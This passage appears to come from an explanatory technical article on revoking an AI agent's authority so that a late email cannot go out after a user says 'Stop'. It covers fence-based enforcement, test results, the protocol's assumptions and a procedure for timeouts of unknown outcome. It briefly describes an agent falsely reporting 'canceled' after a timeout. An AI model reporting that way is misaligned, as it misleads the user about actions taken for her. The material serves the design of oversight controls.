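| What the system did | Late actions accepted |
|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 of 2 |
| Cancellation and retired grant, no fence | 1 of 1 |
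| Cancellation, retired grant and fence | 0 of 2 |
| The same, after a restart or from a program with old data | 0 of 2 |

All 17 cases ended as expected. A separately written program confirmed every result and rejected all 44 records the researchers had altered to hide a violation. The tests clearly show that the fence is what stops the late action. But they ran on one machine with harmless placeholder actions, so they don't show whether real mail, payment or calendar services could take part.

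The nine assumptions are demanding. The company has to know every service through which Alice's grant could take effect. Each service must list the work it has accepted, refuse requests made under the old authority once its fence is up, and report truthfully. A signature proves who made a report but not that the report is complete. If a service offers neither a fence nor a complete list of its work, the protocol returns "indeterminate" however long the company waits. Zhu and Wang prove that no method can do better from the remaining evidence, because a service with a late email pending can look exactly like one without.

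Few outside services are likely to offer all this soon. A company can instead put the fence at its own mail gateway, provided that Mailer cannot send mail any other way. The certificate would then cover everything until the gateway hands a message to the mail service, but not what the service does next.

### When nobody knows whether the mail went out

Suppose Mailer submits Alice's message at 2:00, the connection times out ten seconds later, and Alice says "Stop" just after that. The mail service may never have received the message, may have sent it without the reply reaching Mailer, or may be about to send it.

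Withdrawing permission blocks a second attempt in all three cases, but it doesn't show which one happened. A program that treats the timeout as a failure and reports "canceled" could mislead Alice, since Alex may already be reading the plan. Repeating the request under the same identifier isn't safe either, because if the first attempt failed, the repeat sends the email Alice wanted to stop.

The company needs a way to ask about the first attempt without making another:

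1. The enforcement point refuses further attempts and records the outcome as unknown.
2. Trusted software asks the mail service what happened to the request with that identifier. It uses its own permission to look this up, because withdrawing Mailer's access may have removed Mailer's.
3. If the service reports that it sent the message, the software tells Alice. Sending Alex a correction is a new action that needs its own permission.
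4. If the service has no record of the request, the request may still be on its way. The software asks the service to refuse that identifier from now on. Once the service confirms that it has done so and hasn't sent the message, the software can tell Alice that the plan didn't go out.

AID-Guard, a system that Zhu and Wang describe, similarly treats a request as unresolved until it has either a final result or proof that nothing happened, together with a barrier against late delivery.

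Many services may not support the last step, and some may not offer the lookup either. Without the lookup, the outcome stays unknown, so Planner should tell Alice that it has blocked further attempts but that the first may have reached Alex Reed. She can then call him before he uses the wrong figures.
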